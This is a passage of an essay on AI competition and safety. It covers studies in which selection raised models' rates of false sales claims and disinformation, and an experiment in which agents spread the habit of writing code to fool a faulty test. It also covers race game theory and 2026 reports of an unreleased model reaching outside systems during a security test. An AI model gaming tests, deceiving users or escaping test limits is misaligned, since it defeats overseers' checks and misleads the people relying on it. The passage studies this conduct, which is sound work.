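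This supports Hendrycks's claim that people can breed a bad trait without wanting it, since nobody asked for lies and rewarding the winners was enough to produce them. But it is also domestication in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because the researchers controlled the training and could have removed false pitches before using them. Doing so might not have reduced sales much. One version of the training raised Qwen's small rate of false sales claims by more than half, from 0.91% to 1.43%, but barely increased its sales. Llama's social media posts became more popular while their rate of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. In these cases winning did not require dishonesty, which fits the view that some values can be kept without giving up much competitive advantage.

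Bad behaviour can also spread without any selection in a market. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied imitation in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty and failed correct code. They could report the fault, or break their instructions and cheat by writing code to fool the test. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer turned down all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway.

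The models never changed during the experiments, and nobody made extra copies of the agents that cheated successfully. Still, Hendrycks counts imitation as a form of heredity, and here a habit spread even though people controlled every system's reproduction. That is a gap in domestication as Boudry and Friederich define it. The heredity was weak, however. Darwinian evolution needs traits that last for many generations, and this one barely lasted beyond a single task. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figure was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating passed from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents tested on a second problem cheated.

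The models also differed in ways that careful developers could select for. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Developers who wanted more systems like it would have to test them in groups, because several of the models that copied their teammates' cheating had rarely cheated when they worked alone.

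## Does AI make dangerous races worse, and can the competitors coordinate?

Developers in a race may feel they have no time to test their AI systems. On the longer AI Impacts page, Grace, Young and Hart argue that better information about who is ahead can reduce racing, because rivals have much less reason to race once they know who will win. A company that knew it was hopelessly behind would gain nothing by skipping safety tests, and the leader could then take the time to run them.

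Game-theoretic models support the claim when one side is far ahead, but when rivals are close, learning how close they are can make both more reckless.

### When rivals can see each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

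A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping all its precautions, so skill matters more than risk-taking when μ is high. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
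| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. Telling each team about the other never helps between bitter rivals and often does harm, but it does help in the last row, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters little.

A leader that knows its rival's capability takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller. If the enmity between the teams, e, is 1, a leader that is 0.9 ahead accepts a 10% risk of disaster, while one that is only 0.1 ahead accepts a 90% risk. When teams know only their own capability, strong teams are careful and weak ones take large risks, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak.

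In this model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a number m, called decisiveness. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−m·d)). If one of two equally capable states cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.5% when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50.

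In the main illustration, which assumes high enmity, sharing information raises the risk of disaster when m is above about 6 and lowers it when m is below that. If luck matters a great deal, a state gains so little by cutting corners that even close rivals stay fairly careful.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find Cold War cases suggesting that accurate information about a rival can either calm a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile production, and the US Air Force believed him. The United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961 it had 40, and it learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information would probably have calmed that race. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, showed the United States that its rival was slightly ahead in satellites, and President Eisenhower sped up a programme that he had given low priority.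 These cases were picked to illustrate the model, so they cannot show how often each effect occurs.

Whether information makes an AI race more dangerous depends largely on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect rivals to see a race as decisive when progress looks fast and predictable. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that scaling laws, which relate an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it, seem to let developers forecast progress years ahead. If he is right, information may make a race between close AI competitors more dangerous.

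Even a wide gap between competitors does not always prevent risk-taking. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model in which a moderately hostile laggard will not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, but a laggard that cannot bear to lose may use it even when far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues give North Korea's nuclear programme as an example.

### More firms in the race

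*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. In this model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger part into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

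When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a firm that drops out still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Tan's *The Suicide Region* describes a similar trap for the United States and China. This incentive to stay in the race could explain why some executives warn of disaster and ask for regulation but keep building AI.

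The critical number also affects policy. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms it also makes a catastrophe less likely, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Limiting computing power in such a market could therefore make a catastrophe more likely. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can slow its rivals by committing itself to safety, if the rivals believe the commitment. The resulting race can be better for everyone, including the firm that slowed first.

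Armstrong and colleagues agree that extra competitors usually add to the danger, with one exception. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make it less likely that a weak, reckless team will win.

### An example with two firms

Whether two rivals can agree to hold back depends on how the prize compares with the loss from a disaster. Suppose each firm loses 100 in a disaster, whichever firm causes it. The chance of a disaster is 15% if a single firm races and 17% if both do. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a prize, and two racers are equally likely to win it.

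The table gives one firm's expected result for two sizes of prize. With a prize of 10, a firm that races alone can expect 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If both race, each can expect 0.83 × 5 − 0.17 × 100 = −12.85.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Prize of 10: hold back** | 0 | −15 |
| **Prize of 10: race** | −6.5 | −12.85 |
| **Prize of 20: hold back** | 0 | −15 |
| **Prize of 20: race** | 2 | −8.7 |

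With a prize of 10, racing is better only if the rival races. This is an assurance game, in which each firm prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will too. The firms need trust and some way to check on each other, but nobody has to punish them. They do not need much trust, since racing makes sense for a firm only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to race. If the prize were 15, that figure would fall to 35%.

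With a prize of 20, each firm does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Even a firm that is sure its rival will hold back can expect to gain 2 by cheating, so trust is not enough. Players who meet repeatedly can often deter each other from cheating by threatening to retaliate, but that fails if one victory ends the contest. The firms therefore need enforcement. A guaranteed penalty of more than 2 would turn the dilemma into an assurance game, and one of more than 6.3 would make holding back the better choice even against a rival that raced. If inspectors caught only half of the cheats, the penalties would have to be twice as large.

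The game changes when the prize reaches about 17.6. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, gives a general rule for such cases. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a risk of more than 10% makes the race an assurance game, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. One reader replied that the prize might be enormous for a leader who hopes AI will save him from ageing and death.

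Firms' beliefs about the risk matter as much as the true risk. With a prize of 10, a firm that estimated the danger of racing alone at 5% would expect to gain 4.5 from it, and would want to race even if its rival held back. Good evidence about the danger could therefore partly substitute for a treaty, though a firm that dismissed the evidence could still lead a worried rival to race.

### Have people held back before?

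*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes several ways to coordinate without a grand agreement. One is good evidence of the danger. If people understood that a certain kind of AI would probably kill its makers, they would not need a treaty to avoid building it. Grace compares this to eating sand, which almost nobody does because almost nobody wants to. Stigma, professional norms and similar laws in different countries can also hold people back.

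Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for reasons of safety or ethics. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Many countries have largely avoided cloning people or editing their genes, without any explicit agreement between them. These are good counterexamples to the idea that people build every valuable technology. They give less reason to expect restraint in a race, since a country that edited its children's genes would wait decades for any advantage.

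Grace also argues that a rival's racing is not always a reason to race. In one of her models, the rival puts everything into speed, its system gets half the benefit of your safety work, and unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom. Your best choice is still to put everything into safety and let the rival win, because that is better than winning with a less safe system yourself. Grace calls her models flawed, and this result depends on the rival using your safety research.

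The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a harder test of coordination because nuclear weapons offered a real military advantage. States without them agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. *The IAEA Solution* models this kind of bargain and finds that it can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because a laggard that broke it would lose the leader's help.

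In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build them but did not, and South Africa dismantled the six weapons it had built in secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the explanation, because alliances and the threat of retaliation also discouraged states from building weapons.

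Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons restrained the leading nuclear powers much less than they restrained other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union kept enlarging their combined arsenal until the mid-1980s. An agreement to slow down AI would have to bind the leading companies and countries, which have the most to give up. It would also be harder to verify, because software is harder to inspect than uranium enrichment.

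### One company holding back

OpenAI slowed some of its AI development on its own in 2026. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reported that in August the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a security test. OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to the computing the company needed, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October, because it fell short in alignment tests.

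These decisions show that a leading developer can exercise some caution despite competition, but they are weaker evidence that it will accept a lasting disadvantage. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers also may not want a deceptive model, so shelving one partly serves the company's own interests.

Some companies have also made their caution depend on their rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* stated that the company might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it confirmed that the risks had changed, announced the adjustment publicly, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards more protective. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation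 of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping would not help anyone if other companies carried on. A firm in the two-firm example would reason the same way if it expected its rival to race.

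Dafoe thinks history supports this reasoning. He told 80,000 Hours that technology only opens a door, and that military and economic competition "forces us through". His best example is Japan, whose rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. By his account, this lasted about two centuries. Then in 1853 an American fleet arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and within a few decades Japan had industrialised.

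But Japan gave up guns unilaterally, and Commodore Perry could threaten it because the United States had not given them up. The example is therefore stronger evidence against restraint by one party than against restraint by all of them. Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era. Two centuries is also a long delay, and Grace complains that people often treat a delay as worthless because it cannot last forever. However, AI developers lack the protection that the ocean gave Japan, so a delay by one company might last only months.

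### Holding back together

Competing AI companies have shown some signs of joint restraint. On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that the two companies had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found in encryption, and were adding safeguards against new attacks. The US National Security Agency had asked them to pause this research, according to a New York Times report summarised by Digg, but the statement announced no pause. The two close competitors agreed to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, which is a much smaller sacrifice than agreeing to slow down.

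OpenAI has proposed something more demanding, industry-wide limits on AI development. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for developers to promise not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also asked AI companies to agree on limits, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The company argues that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground, while under common rules each would know what its rivals had to do (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Players in an assurance game would solve their problem this way, but OpenAI has not yet set the threshold or explained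 how a company would pass the check.

Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that the usual score is not comparable between companies. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split words into more tokens. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to the limit than they are. Scoring every model per character on the same text would remove most of this distortion.

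Companies that publish their scores to prove they are keeping to a limit also reveal how close they are to each other, and in the race models this knowledge can make a decisive race more dangerous. Independent inspectors could avoid this by reporting only whether each company had stayed below the limit. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements need.

Governments have made less progress. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", according to Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front*, but he gave no details.

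US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. An incident channel may help prevent a false alarm from becoming a war, and regular talks can build trust. But without a text, neither country can say exactly what the other has promised, and inspectors would have no terms to check compliance against.
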